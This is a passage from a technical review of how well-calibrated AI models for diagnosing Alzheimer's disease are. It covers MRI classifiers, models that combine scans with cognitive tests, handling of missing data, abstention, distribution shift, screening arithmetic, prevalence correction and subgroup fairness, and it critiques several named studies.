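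The conformal guarantee also holds only on average across patients. Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?*, applied the method to forecasts of amyloid, tau, brain and cognitive measurements, where it gives a range of values instead of a set of diagnoses. In ADNI, the 90% ranges contained the true values often enough overall, but at only 33 of 40 visits by people whose CDR-SB was above 4. The errors were larger for sicker patients, so a range that suited the whole group was too narrow for them. Across ADNI and OASIS-3, coverage fell short of the target by 6.1 points on average in high-risk groups defined by genes or severity, but did not fall short on average in groups defined by age, sex, education or race.

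Calibrating each group separately did not solve the problem, because some groups were too small. With only four calibration patients, a finite range can guarantee at most 80% coverage. Zhong and colleagues pooled more data for the small groups and set a minimum width. This raised coverage for the group with high CDR-SB scores to 90%, but made the ranges about twice as wide. They report 57 shortfalls in 68 checks, but that figure seems to count failures of both the whole-group and separate methods. In the ADNI results they list, the whole-group ranges fall more than one percentage point short in only 6 of 18 checks.

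### An MRI classifier that was underconfident

In *HybridDualPathNet*, Nirjala and Patel (2026) applied temperature scaling and conformal prediction to a network that uses only MRI and classifies single slices as Alzheimer's disease, Parkinson's disease or healthy. They trained and tested it on 17,859 slices from ADNI and a public collection on Kaggle, and it was 73.4% accurate.

The best temperature was 0.60, which reduced ECE from 0.130 to 0.015. A temperature below 1 raises the model's confidence, so the network had been underconfident. With two diagnoses, a temperature of 0.60 turns a stated confidence of 70% into 80%.

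The training method probably explains the underconfidence. Nirjala and Patel used focal loss, which multiplies the log loss by (1 − p)², where p is the probability the network assigns to the true diagnosis. At p = 0.90 this factor is 0.01, so raising p further barely reduces the loss. They also used label smoothing, which sets the target for p at about 97% instead of 100%. Both methods counter the overconfidence that Guo and colleagues described, and here they seem to have overcorrected.

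The Brier score fell from 0.261 to 0.235, but this is hard to interpret. If the score measured only whether each answer was right, a model with 73% accuracy that gave every answer 73% confidence would score about 0.20. Nirjala and Patel's figure must therefore be on another scale or contain an error.

A more serious problem is that the ECE of 0.015 covers both sources together. The network was right for 91.2% of the Kaggle slices but only 59.2% of the ADNI slices, where it labelled about 60% of healthy slices as diseased. If its average confidence were 73% in both sources, it would be 18 points too low for Kaggle and 14 points too high for ADNI, and the two errors would largely cancel out in the overall ECE. Nirjala and Patel do not report ECE for each source, so the real errors could be smaller. A hospital whose scans resembled ADNI's could still get badly overconfident predictions from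 a model with a very low overall ECE.

The ADNI result also comes from only 47 people. They contributed 10,020 slices, so the 1,580 in the test set probably represent about seven of them. The Kaggle collection has no patient identifiers, so slices from one brain could be in both the training and test sets, which probably inflated the Kaggle accuracy.

The conformal sets contained the true diagnosis for 89.5% of slices, close to the 90% target, and included an average of 1.49 of the three possible diagnoses. If every set contained one or two diagnoses, about half would have contained two. This rate of including the true diagnosis may have differed between the sources. If all the misses were ADNI slices, it would have been only about 82% for ADNI.

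Nirjala and Patel averaged the coverage over 20 random calibration splits. If they split by slice, as their description suggests, they used images of the same person both to set the cut-off and to test it. The 89.5% would then be weak evidence of coverage for a new patient, even one from the same scanner.

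## Whether adding cognitive tests makes the confidence more reliable

If an MRI model gives a patient a 60% chance of Alzheimer's dementia, the doctor has little to act on. A clear cognitive test result could move that probability towards 0% or 100%, and a result that contradicts the scan could lower a confidence that was too high. The hypothesis is that a combined model is both more accurate and better calibrated than a single-source model, but the evidence for this is weak. In the most useful study, one method of combining four sources kept the probabilities well calibrated, while another method using the same sources gave the worst-calibrated model of all.

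### What a second source can change

Suppose an MRI model gives each of 100 people a 60% chance of having Alzheimer's disease, and 60 of them have it. All 100 then take a memory test that is abnormal in 80% of people with the disease and 20% of people without it.

| Information | People | With the disease | Share with the disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan only | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| Scan and an abnormal test | 56 | 48 | 86% |
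| Scan and a normal test | 44 | 12 | 27% |

The MRI model and a combined model that learns these shares both have an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero. Adding the cognitive test lowers the Brier score from 0.240 to 0.156 because the test helps separate the sick from the healthy, so the new probabilities are more informative but no more reliable. The test can improve calibration only if the MRI model is miscalibrated.

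Many large MRI networks are overconfident. A small model with one weight for each cognitive test score is much less able to memorise its training patients, so its confidence is usually closer to its accuracy. A network that relies partly on the scores may therefore be less overconfident than one that relies on the scan alone.

Disagreement between the scan and the tests should also lower confidence. If a scan raises the odds of disease fourfold and a memory test lowers them fourfold, the probability returns to the base rate. A model can learn this only from patients whose scan and tests disagree, who are a minority in any training set.

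### How a second source can do harm

If a combined model counts overlapping evidence from the scan and the tests twice, it becomes too confident when they agree. This double counting may occur in patients with LATE.

A different problem arises when one input dominates. The combined networks of Brima and colleagues, for example, seem to have taken nearly all their information from the MMSE. If a healthy person with little schooling scores badly on that test, a normal scan should lower the model's confidence in dementia, but such a model gives the scan so little weight that the probability barely changes.

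Faulty inputs can raise a model's confidence. A logistic regression adds up the evidence from each input and converts the total into a probability. Suppose a patient's test scores contribute −1 and a normal hippocampus contributes 0, which gives a 27% chance of AD. If the software mismeasures the hippocampus as five standard deviations too small, and each standard deviation adds 1, the total becomes 4 and the probability 98%. A larger error in the same direction would push the probability even closer to 100%. A developer can prevent this by rejecting values outside a plausible range.

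Adding cognitive tests can make a model's confidence look more reliable than it is if the test results also helped doctors make the diagnosis that the model is trained to predict. *Decision Strategies in AI-Based Ensemble Models in Opportunistic Alzheimer's Detection* (Hammonds, Eftestøl and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier model whose accuracy rose from 68.85% to 93.44% when its developers added clinical data to the scans. If data like these helped to set the diagnosis, a model can predict it with high confidence and nearly always be right, which gives a low expected calibration error (ECE). But that low ECE applies to the doctors' diagnosis, which can differ from what is found in the brain. In the autopsy study that the Alzheimer's Association cites, only about 85% of patients with apparent Alzheimer's dementia had the brain changes of Alzheimer's, so a 97% chance of receiving the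 diagnosis is closer to an 82% chance of having those changes.

### The same four sources, combined in two ways

Tanzi and colleagues provide the most useful comparison here because they measured calibration for tau PET, MRI and blood tests, separately and combined, in the same 881 people. Their study tests whether combining these sources improves calibration, but not whether adding cognitive tests does, because it included no cognitive scores.

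| Model | Accuracy (CN, MCI or AD) | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Tau PET | 62.3% | 0.075 |
| MRI | 64.9% | 0.060 |
| Regional brain measurements and blood tests | 67.1% | 0.054 |
| Tau PET and blood tests, in two stages | 62.8% | 0.040 |
| Weighted average of all four | 70.3% | 0.094 |
| Logistic regression on all four | 68.7% | 0.032 |

The weighted average was the most accurate model and the worst calibrated. Its log loss, which reflects both accuracy and calibration, was 0.710, almost the same as the best single model's 0.714. Tanzi and colleagues attribute the calibration error to averaging, which pulls probabilities towards the middle. If all the error was underconfidence, the model was on average about 61% confident but 70% accurate.

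Averaging has this effect even when every source is perfectly calibrated. Let p₁ and p₂ be calibrated probabilities from two sources, and let m = wp₁ + (1 − w)p₂ be their weighted average. If a researcher plots the outcome, 1 for disease and 0 for no disease, against m, the best-fitting straight line has the slope

slope = 1 + w(1 − w) × Var(p₁ − p₂) / Var(m)

Here Var is the variance, which measures how much a quantity differs between patients. A calibrated average would have a slope of 1. The second term is positive whenever the gap between the sources varies from patient to patient, so the true probabilities are more extreme than the average. If each source's probabilities have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the correlation between them is 0.5 and the weights are equal, the slope is 1.33. In a clinic where 40% of patients have the disease, a patient with an average of 70%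 then has about an 80% chance of having it.

Averaging may not be the only cause, because the two-stage model contributed its final decision, recoded in the format of probabilities, instead of its actual probabilities.

The logistic regression received the same four sets of predictions, along with measures of each source's confidence and of the agreement between sources. It could therefore learn to lower its confidence when the sources conflicted, as the hypothesis requires. However, its good calibration may simply result from training, which minimises the log loss of the combined probability, whereas the average used fixed weights that were not fitted to data. Tanzi and colleagues could have separated these explanations by testing the regression without the agreement measures, but they did not.

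Platt scaling worsened this regression's calibration and doubled the number of people it misclassified as AD instead of CN or the reverse, from 9 to 18. Tanzi and colleagues tried such corrections only on the regression, although the weighted average had more room for improvement. A temperature below 1 might have corrected much of the average's underconfidence.

### Combining models without adding information

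Hammonds and colleagues combined several models that all used the same MRI scan. This added no new information about the patient, so any change in calibration must come from combining the models.

The study used 651 participants from the third phase of ADNI, of whom 361 were CN, 222 had MCI and 68 had AD. It set aside a fifth of the participants for testing, trained each of three network designs five times on different parts of the remaining data, and averaged the probabilities from the five versions. The table reports balanced accuracy, which is the percentage of people classified correctly in each of the three groups, averaged across the groups. A model that gives everyone the same answer scores 33.3%.

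| Network design | Balanced accuracy, single models | Balanced accuracy, best combination | ECE, single models | ECE, best combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Custom 1 | 52.7% | 60.8% | 0.174 | 0.164 |
| Custom 2 | 41.7% | 45.6% | 0.182 | 0.141 |
| ResNet-18 | 34.8% | 37.1% | 0.269 | 0.240 |

Combining models improved both measures for all three designs, although the expected calibration error (ECE) remained large. A developer who adds cognitive tests by averaging the predictions of an MRI model and a test-score model could see a similar fall in ECE and wrongly credit the tests. To rule this out, the developer would have to compare the result with an average of two MRI models.

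Among the single models, the more accurate ones were often worse calibrated. The best version of Custom 1 had a balanced accuracy of 60.2% and the highest ECE of its group, 0.192. One version of ResNet-18 had a balanced accuracy of 33.3%, no better than always giving the same answer, but the lowest ECE of its group, 0.165. The two most accurate versions of ResNet-18 had ECEs of 0.301 and 0.375. When Hammonds and colleagues gave the more accurate versions of ResNet-18 more weight in the average, the combined model's ECE rose from 0.240 to 0.310.

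The test set is too small to show small differences reliably. It contained about 130 people, only about 14 of them with AD, yet the published intervals for balanced accuracy extend only about one percentage point to either side. The intervals are that narrow because they describe the average over 100 resamples of the test set and leave out the uncertainty that comes from having so few people. The differences reported as significant may therefore be due to chance.

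### Why calibration errors from different studies cannot be ranked

The model with the lowest ECE among these studies probably used cognitive scores. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Transition-Based Digital Twin Modelling for Alzheimer's Disease under Sparse Longitudinal Data*, predicted a person's diagnosis at the next visit, six months later, from data from the current one. They started with 385 cognitive, clinical and MRI variables from 760 ADNI participants, and an algorithm chose the 15 that were most informative and overlapped least with one another. The model was 90.6% accurate, with an ECE of 0.0185.

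This result does not show that cognitive tests improve calibration. The paper does not list the 15 variables, so the role of the cognitive scores is unknown, and it gives no ECE for a model without them. The task also favours a low ECE, because few people change diagnosis in six months and ADNI's staff use cognitive tests to assign each diagnosis. A model with such scores could therefore be nearly certain of the next label and usually right. A logistic regression on the same 15 variables was almost as accurate as the network (93.6% against 94.3% on the validation data), so the accuracy came mostly from the choice of variables.

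Chance also affects the figures differently. The ECE that a perfectly calibrated model would get by chance is roughly

0.8 × √(a(1 − a)) × √(G/n)

where a is its accuracy, n is the number of test cases and G is the number of confidence groups that contain cases. The last column of the table assumes seven such groups.

| Study | Inputs | Test cases | ECE | ECE expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
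| *ADD-Net+* | MRI slices | 960 slices | 0.084 | 0.02 |
| Hammonds and colleagues | MRI | about 130 people | 0.141 to 0.240 | 0.09 |
| Tanzi and colleagues | Tau PET, MRI and blood tests | 881 people | 0.032 or 0.094 | 0.03 |
| Huang and colleagues | 15 variables from a cognitive, clinical and MRI pool | about 200 pairs of visits from 76 people | 0.0185 | 0.04 |

The ECE of 0.0185 is lower than chance alone would be expected to give a perfectly calibrated model, so it is partly due to luck or to how the answers were grouped. It doesn't show that the model is better calibrated than the logistic regression of Tanzi and colleagues, whose ECE of 0.032 is also about what a perfectly calibrated model would score. An ECE of 0.141 could include a good deal of chance error if it came from 130 people, but it would mean serious miscalibration if it came from 881.

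The models also do different tasks. The *ADD-Net+* model sorts single slices into four stages of dementia, and slices from one person may be in both its training and test data. That could make its confidence look more reliable than it would be for a new patient. Averaging predictions, correcting them afterwards or grouping them into 15 confidence bins instead of 10 would also change the ECE. A table like this one therefore cannot show whether MRI, cognitive tests or both give the most reliable confidence.

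### A model built for missing tests

Among these studies, NITROGEN, the model of Schneuwly Diaz and colleagues, is the most direct attempt to make a model's confidence depend on which tests a patient has had. Its inputs are cortical thickness from MRI, age, sex, education, APOE4 status and spinal-fluid measurements of amyloid and tau. MMSE and CDR-SB scores are not inputs, but NITROGEN predicts them in a separate task. Its results therefore show how missing information affects a model's confidence, but not how cognitive tests affect calibration.

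NITROGEN converts each measurement into a list of numbers and uses attention to weight the measurements. For a missing measurement, it adds minus infinity to the comparison value before the softmax, so the weight is exactly zero and no value has to be filled in. A later layer compares each patient with the others in the same batch of up to 128. This could stabilise predictions for people with incomplete records, but it also means that a patient's probability can depend on which other patients are in the batch.

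The researchers trained the model on ADNI, splitting the data by person, and applied it unchanged to AIBL and OASIS-3. They also trained several competing models. On ADNI's validation data, NITROGEN and a simpler attention model were closer to the diagonal of the reliability diagram than the boosted decision trees, which were overconfident. Calibration got worse for every model on OASIS-3. The researchers plot the ECE values without listing them, but the published sensitivity and specificity show how large the problem was for NITROGEN. The model answers "AD" when its stated probability is above 50%, so more than half of those answers should be right if it is well calibrated.

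| Cohort | Share of scans from people with AD | "AD" answers | Share of "AD" answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADNI test data | 37% | 328 | 78% |
| AIBL | 14% | 178 | 61% |
| OASIS-3 | 15% | 1,355 | 22% |

In OASIS-3, only 22% of the people NITROGEN gave more than a 50% chance of AD had the disease. These people accounted for half of the scans, which is enough to make the ECE for the probability of AD at least 0.14. The corresponding figure for the other six models was between 18% and 29% with AD. Schneuwly Diaz and colleagues state that NITROGEN had the lowest ECE in OASIS-3, but a doctor could not have relied on its probabilities. Neither the share of AD scans nor the lack of spinal-fluid tests can explain the failure alone, because AIBL had a similar share and also lacked those tests.

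### Confidence when most of the inputs disappear

Schneuwly Diaz and colleagues also tested whether the finished models could detect AD from the thickness of one region, the left temporal pole. They used 253 ADNI scans, 168 of them from CN people, and replaced the other measurements with missing values. The experiment also shows whether a model's confidence falls when it has less information. The table gives the share of CN scans that each model labelled AD.

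| Model | All inputs | One region, with all non-MRI data | One region only |
|---|---|---|---|
| NITROGEN | 14% | 59% | 100% |
| Simpler attention model (NAIM) | 12% | 70% | 100% |
| Boosted trees (LightGBM) | 14% | 35% | 0% |
| Linear model trained to rely less on often-missing inputs (MA-Lasso) | 20% | 55% | 24% |

A model with almost no information should predict the base rate. In the training data, 43% of scans came from people with AD, so it would have been reasonable to give every scan a probability of about 43%, which would have classified everyone as "CN". NITROGEN instead gave all 253 scans a probability of AD above 50%, although only 34% came from people with AD. Removing measurements raised the predicted risk for most of the healthy people.

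MA-Lasso came closest to the right behaviour. Its probabilities clustered around 50%, and its answers were still somewhat better than chance.

The test was extreme because MRI measurements are nearly complete in ADNI, so the models were trained on almost no patients without them. A combined model trained only on people with an MMSE score could fail in a similar way when a patient cannot complete the MMSE. Hiding inputs at random during training should help, but the developer still has to check the resulting probabilities.

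Filling in a missing test result with a neutral value can bias the prediction. The two-stage model of Tanzi and colleagues assigns a person without blood results a blood-test probability of 50%. In the stage that separates AD from MCI, only 26% of the patients have AD, so 50% counts as evidence for AD. The model also receives markers that record which tests are missing, and it can learn from them to discount the 50%. Without such markers, a missing test could raise a patient's stated risk.

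### Raising the uncertainty and withholding answers

Low confidence can mean that the case is hard or that an important test is missing. The doctor should ask a specialist about a hard case and order any important test that is missing. Schneuwly Diaz and colleagues therefore adjusted NITROGEN's uncertainty according to which kinds of data each patient lacked.

They started from the entropy of the probability p:

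H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is 1 when p is 50% and 0 when p is 0% or 100%. They multiplied it by a factor that grows with the importance of the missing data:

adjusted H = H × (1 + 0.4 × total importance of the missing kinds of data)

The study measured each input's importance by shuffling its values among patients and recording how much the predictions changed, then scaled the results to add up to 1. The model withholds its answer if the adjusted entropy is above 0.9, which for a patient with complete data means a probability between about 32% and 68%. Spinal-fluid results were missing for 70% of the samples, and the adjustment raised average entropy by about 4%, which suggests that it multiplies entropy by about 1.06 for people without those results. The model would then withhold answers for them between about 28% and 72%, so a patient with a stated risk of 70% gets an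 answer with a spinal-fluid test but not without one.

These are the results for 882 ADNI validation scans, where the task was to tell AD from CN:

| Rule | Scans answered | Accuracy | Errors remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer every scan | 882 | 86.2% | 122 |
| Withhold if entropy is above 0.9 | 774 | 89.3% | 83 |
| Withhold if adjusted entropy is above 0.9 | 756 | 90.0% | 76 |

Withholding 12% of the answers raised accuracy by about three percentage points, and withholding 14% under the adjusted rule raised it by almost four. The withheld answers were much less reliable than the rest (63.5% accurate under the adjusted rule), so uncertainty does identify doubtful cases. But 76 of the 122 errors were not withheld, and the model gave all of them fairly high confidence.

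The adjustment contributed very little. It withheld 18 more answers, 7 wrong and 11 right. Withholding the 18 next most doubtful answers by plain entropy might have done as well, but the researchers did not test this. Their significance test compared the rule with withholding answers at random, which almost any sensible measure of uncertainty would beat. They also chose the 0.4 in the formula using the same 882 scans, so the gain could be smaller for new patients. Schneuwly Diaz and colleagues call the improvement modest and point out that the model's probability may already reflect the missing data, in which case the adjustment counts the missing data twice.

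The design also limits which errors the rule can catch. The importance scores add up to 1, so the factor can never exceed 1.4. Even with every input missing, the model would withhold only probabilities between about 16% and 84%, and a wrong answer with 90% confidence would still reach the doctor. In a clinic that never does spinal taps, every patient gets the same factor, so the rule works like a lower threshold. The adjustment leaves the probability unchanged, so if the model answers at all, it still gives 70% to a patient whose stated risk should have been 40%.

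Low confidence can also help identify some errors by MRI-only models. The model in *ADD-Net+* was right for 861 slices, mostly with more than 80% confidence, and wrong for 99, mostly with 40% to 80% confidence. These results do not settle whether adding cognitive tests lets a model classify more patients at the same accuracy.

### The experiment that would answer the question

A direct test would compare the calibration of models with and without cognitive scores on the same people:

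1. Recruit people who have an MRI scan, cognitive test scores and an amyloid PET scan. Use amyloid as the main target, to avoid circular labels, and repeat the analysis with the clinicians' diagnosis.
2. Train an MRI-only model, a tests-only model and a combined model on the same training data, with equal tuning and several random starting points. Add an average of two MRI-only models, to measure the effect of combining alone.
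3. Correct all the models by the same method, using people who are in neither the training nor the test set. Report the results before and after correction, since a difference that disappears after temperature scaling is cheap to fix without cognitive tests.
4. Compare the Brier score, the calibration intercept and slope, and the ECE. Give a paired interval for each difference between models.
5. Define conflict in advance, for example an MRI-only probability above 70% and a tests-only probability below 30%, or the reverse. In that group, compare the combined model's stated probabilities with the observed share of people who have the condition.
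6. Damage the inputs. With the scan removed, the combined model should return roughly the same probability as the tests-only model. With another person's scan in its place, the combined model's confidence should fall on average. If it stays the same, the model is hardly using the scan.

A better Brier score with the same calibration slope would mean the tests add information without making the confidence more reliable. A slope closer to 1 in the combined model, before and after correction and in the conflict group, would support the hypothesis. If the improvement appeared for the clinicians' diagnosis but not for amyloid, circular labels would probably explain it.

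The size of the study depends on how many people with conflicting results it needs. If 15% of people have conflicting results, a test group of 670 would include about 100 of them, enough to estimate the observed share to within about 10 percentage points. Halving that margin would require 400 people with conflicting results, or about 2,700 people in all. Schneuwly Diaz and colleagues used ADNI data from 1,776 people, so researchers would need to pool several cohorts, ideally ones that used the same cognitive tests.

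## Using the model on a new population or for screening

*From Single-Modal to Multi-Modal Artificial Intelligence in Alzheimer's Disease*, a 2026 review of 278 studies, found that close to 92% used a single database and about 58% used ADNI. Models usually perform worse on data from elsewhere. According to *Diagnostic and prognostic multimodal prediction models in Alzheimer's disease*, a 2025 review, the AUC fell in eight of the eleven studies that tested a model on an outside dataset. Before using such a model, a hospital has to find out how its patients differ from the training cohort. Some differences can be corrected with a short calculation, while others require new training data or new diagnoses.

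### What changes between a cohort and a clinic

The model's inputs can change at a new clinic. A new scanner may give sharper or darker images, so the software measures the same hippocampus slightly differently. The patients may also be older, or have had more small strokes, than ADNI's volunteers. *Improving the Clinical Generalizability of Machine Learning-Based Alzheimer's Disease Detection* calls this change in inputs covariate shift. A developer can reduce it by converting the new scanner's measurements to the old scale, or by retraining the model on scans like the clinic's.

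The share of patients with the disease can differ between populations even if the scanners are identical. AD patients made up a quarter of ADNI-1's planned volunteers, but may make up 5% of older patients in a general practice. The review calls this label shift, and a formula can often correct for it.

The meaning of the label can also change, which the review calls concept shift. *Adversarial confound regression and uncertainty measurements to classify heterogeneous clinical MRI* (2022) used scans from the Mass General Brigham hospitals in Boston and inferred Alzheimer's mainly from prescriptions of four dementia drugs, because the records listed drugs more consistently than diagnostic codes. Doctors prescribe some of these drugs for other dementias too, so a model that matched the labels perfectly would partly be detecting prescribing habits. The paper also gives the diagnostic code for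 Alzheimer's as G35, which is multiple sclerosis, instead of G30, probably a misprint.

In *Accuracy of MRI Classification Algorithms in a Tertiary Memory Center* (2020), three neurologists at a Paris memory centre made each diagnosis from clinical, biological and imaging data, choosing among AD, frontotemporal dementia, Lewy body dementia, depression and several rarer conditions. A model that can answer only CN, MCI or AD cannot give the correct diagnosis for many of these patients. No formula corrects this, so someone has to diagnose a sample of the clinic's patients again, using the rule that produced the training labels.

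The three changes usually occur together, as they did when Brima and colleagues applied their models to OASIS-3, so it is hard to tell which one caused a fall in accuracy. Comparing similar people helps. If CN people in the clinic have smaller hippocampi than CN people of the same age and sex in the training cohort, the scanner or the software is a likely cause, whatever the share of patients with AD.

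### The arithmetic of screening

Screening tests people who have no recognised symptoms. Few of them have the disease, which lowers the positive predictive value. With a model that has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, a positive result is right 90% of the time when half of those tested are ill. If the same model screens 1,000 people of whom 50 are ill, it flags 45 of those 50 and 95 of the 950 healthy people, so a positive result is right only 32% of the time.

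The MMSE alone performs about this well at detecting dementia. USPSTF's *Cognitive Impairment in Older Adults* (2020), a statement by the US Preventive Services Task Force, pooled 14 studies of 11,972 people and found a sensitivity of 89% and a specificity of 90%. It also gives the share of Americans with dementia in each age group. Together, these figures predict what would happen if a programme tested 1,000 people of each age:

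| Age | Have dementia | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of positive results that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 to 74 | 32 | 28 | 97 | 23% |
| 75 to 84 | 99 | 88 | 90 | 49% |
| 85 or over | 293 | 261 | 71 | 79% |

In real screening, a positive result would be right less often than in the table, because the table includes people who already have a diagnosis. The USPSTF cites estimates that primary care has missed 29% to 76% of patients with dementia. If doctors had already diagnosed half the cases among people aged 75 to 84, about 5% of those without a diagnosis would have dementia, and a positive result would be right a third of the time.

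A scan could remove some of the false alarms. In the example with 50 ill people, 140 people fail the cognitive test. If the programme scanned only those 140, and the scan performed as well as medial temporal shrinkage did in the systematic review (85% sensitivity and 88% specificity), it would be positive for 38 of the 45 ill people and 11 of the 95 people without Alzheimer's, so 77% of the final positives would be right. But that review compared people with Alzheimer's with healthy people, and many people who fail a memory test without having Alzheimer's have had strokes or have LATE. If the scan cleared only 60% of the 95, half of the final positives would be right. Either way, the programme would miss 12 of the 50 ill people, compared with 5 using the cognitive test alone.

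*Deep Learning for AD Risk Screening and Progression Prediction* reports that 70.4% of positive results in the Chinese cohort were correct. Given the reported sensitivity of 95.2% and specificity of 85.6%, about a quarter of that cohort must have had AD. In a population where 5% have AD, only 26% of positive results would be correct at the same sensitivity and specificity. The researchers also chose the cut-off of 0.38 on the cohort they were testing, so the reported sensitivity and specificity are somewhat higher than they would be in a new group.

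### Correcting a probability for prevalence

Prevalence is the share of people who have a condition. A model's probability combines the evidence about one patient with the prevalence in the training data, so a developer can replace the training prevalence with the clinic's and leave the evidence as it is:

new odds = stated odds × (odds in the clinic / odds in the training data)

Suppose 18.7% of the people in a model's training data have AD, compared with 5% of a clinic's patients, and the model gives one of those patients a 70% probability of AD.

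1. The stated odds are 0.70/0.30 = 2.33.
2. The odds in the training data are 0.187/0.813 = 0.230, and in the clinic 0.05/0.95 = 0.053.
3. The new odds are 2.33 × 0.053/0.230 = 0.53, which is a probability of 35%.

A stated 50% becomes 19%, and a stated 95% becomes 81%. A patient is more likely than not to have AD only if the model's stated probability is above 81%. In a specialist clinic where 40% of patients have AD, the correction instead raises a stated 70% to 87%.

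This upward correction is needed if patients volunteer for research cohorts less often than healthy people. *Artificial Intelligence for Dementia Research Methods Optimization* (2023) explains that a well-calibrated model then underestimates how common the disease is.

The correction adds the same amount to every patient's log-odds, so it doesn't change the patients' ranking or the AUC. With three diagnoses, the developer multiplies the probability of each diagnosis by its share of patients in the clinic divided by its share in the training data, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

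A clinic that doesn't know its prevalence can estimate it from the share of patients the model flags:

prevalence = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a model with 90% sensitivity and specificity flags 14% of patients, the estimated prevalence is (0.14 − 0.10)/(0.90 − 0.10) = 5%. When prevalence is low, a small error in the assumed specificity can change this estimate a lot. If specificity in the clinic were 88%, the estimate would be 2.6%.

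### When the correction fails

The formula assumes that people with AD have the same range of scans and scores in both populations, and that people without AD do too. Screening breaks both assumptions. ADNI-1 enrolled people with an established clinical diagnosis, while screening finds earlier cases with less brain shrinkage and better scores. ADNI also excluded volunteers whose scans showed strokes, which a screening programme cannot do. A small hippocampus and a poor memory score would therefore be weaker evidence for AD than the model learned, and the corrected probability would still be too high.

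A scanner that makes every hippocampus look small has the same effect, as do missing inputs. Correcting for prevalence could not have fixed NITROGEN's poor performance in OASIS-3, since the model did much better in AIBL, where AD was about as common.

The correction must also start from the prevalence implied by the model's training. Many developers train on equal numbers from each group, as Lee and colleagues did, or give rare diagnoses extra weight. A model trained this way behaves as if half the people have the disease, so the correction lowers the stated 70% to 11% where 5% are ill, even if only 18.7% of the original dataset had AD.

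The formula also does not correct a model's overconfidence. If only 55% of the people to whom the model gave a 70% probability of AD in the original population had the disease, the correct probability in the clinic would be 22% instead of 35%. A developer should therefore check calibration in the original population before correcting for prevalence.

### Models on routine hospital scans

Earlier tests on ordinary patients gave poor results. *Alzheimer's disease diagnosis support for brain perfusion SPECT scans* (2026) cites a study by Klöppel and colleagues in which a classifier trained on ADNI had an AUC of 0.96 there and 0.76 in a memory clinic. In *Pre-trained MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification models to classify memory clinic patients* (2020), combining several MRI measures was more accurate than using single measures in the training data, but not among memory clinic patients.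 For example, adding a measure of slow fluctuations in brain activity to a measure of how regions work together raised accuracy in the training data and lowered it in the clinic. The same could happen when a developer adds cognitive scores to a scan, if the scores relate to the diagnosis differently in the new clinic.

*Evaluation of MRI-based machine learning approaches for computer-aided diagnosis of dementia* (2023) was another early test. It used scans from 39 hospitals in Greater Paris, held in a clinical data warehouse (a store of routine hospital records), and identified patients by their diagnostic codes. Some patients had received a contrast agent, which makes blood vessels and some lesions stand out on a scan. If more people in one diagnostic group had received it, a network could separate the groups by the contrast agent instead of by brain shrinkage. Differences in contrast agent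 and image quality inflated balanced accuracy by more than 17 percentage points. Once the researchers removed these differences, the models performed very poorly, and in every version they did considerably worse than on ADNI.

The most detailed recent evidence comes from Reel, Al-Wasity and colleagues (2026), *Predicting future dementia from routine clinical MRI and linked healthcare data*, which used scans from routine care at National Health Service (NHS) hospitals in Tayside and Fife, Scotland. They compared 259 people who later received a dementia diagnosis with 259 people of similar age and sex who did not. Their model used only the shape of the brain, without cognitive scores. It had an AUC of 0.71, a sensitivity of 58.3% and a specificity of 75.3%. It identified half of those who later received an Alzheimer's diagnosis and 69% of those with vascular dementia. Sensitivity was 65% for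 scans taken 12 to 18 months before diagnosis and 56% for those taken 24 to 30 months before.

Of 495 people with dementia and a linked scan, Reel and colleagues kept only 259 after applying their time limits and removing scans with faults or lesions. A hospital would have to deal with many of the people they excluded. The researchers tested the model by cross-validation within the same pool of scans, so the result covers a mixture of scanners but does not show how the model would perform at a hospital that contributed no training data.

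Half the people in the study developed dementia, and a positive result would be right 70% of the time in a group like that. With the same sensitivity and specificity, it would be right 11% of the time in a population where 5% of people will develop dementia.

Reel and colleagues also tested the model with doubtful cases excluded, meaning scans close to the boundary it draws between the two groups. When they kept only the most confident third or so of the scans, accuracy rose to about 80%. If that meant 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity, a positive result would be right only 17% of the time at a prevalence of 5%. A confidence threshold chosen on one mix of patients therefore needs a correction for prevalence before it is used on another.

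A model's performance can also vary with the make of scanner. *Learning Sparse Latent Predictive Foundation Model for Multimodal Neuroimaging* (2026) reports fairly even results across age, sex and race for a model tested on dementia and other conditions using NYU Langone hospital scans. The main gaps were between scanner manufacturers on T2-weighted and FLAIR MRI scans, probably because most of the pretraining scans came from Siemens machines. A hospital with another make of scanner should check how well such a model performs on its own scans before buying it.

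### Ethnicity, sex and education

MRI scans contain signs of a person's sex and race, and a network can use them as a shortcut. For example, if most of the AD patients in the training data are women, the network may treat signs of a female brain as evidence of AD. In *Invisible Attributes, Visible Biases*, Achara, Puyol Anton and colleagues (2025) tested whether networks could identify race and sex from brain scans. They then trained AD classifiers on groups with an uneven mix of race or sex to see whether performance dropped. Using several datasets and two network designs, they found shortcuts and bias for both.

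Other researchers have found no clear gap between groups. *A4-MR* (2026) tested a brain-scan model on ADNI and found no significant differences by sex or age. The model's AUCs for AD, on a scale of 100, were 87.0 for women and 89.2 for men, and between 88.8 and 89.9 in three age groups. Training a model on the group it will be used for does not guarantee better results. With a competing model in the same paper, a classifier trained only on women was 9.2 points worse on women than one trained only on men. The paper still recommends calibrating brain models by age and scanning protocol before use.

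*Calibrated Alzheimer's Conversion Risk in Mild Cognitive Impairment* (2026) tested a model that predicts which ADNI participants with MCI will develop Alzheimer's dementia. The model missed 18.6% of the men who developed it and 15.8% of the women, with widely overlapping intervals. Across seven groups defined by sex, ethnicity and race, the share of cases missed differed by at most 9.2 percentage points. Several racial groups had fewer than 30 people. If 10 people in such a group developed dementia, one more missed case would change the group's miss rate by 10 points, so the study could not have detected a serious disparity in those groups.

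The model's calibration slopes ranged from 1.14 for Black participants to 1.31 for women. Slopes above 1 mean that the probabilities are too cautious. With an intercept of 0, a stated 80% would correspond to 83% at the lower slope and 86% at the higher one. This difference is small for a doctor, but the slopes come from cross-validation within ADNI and could differ in a clinic.

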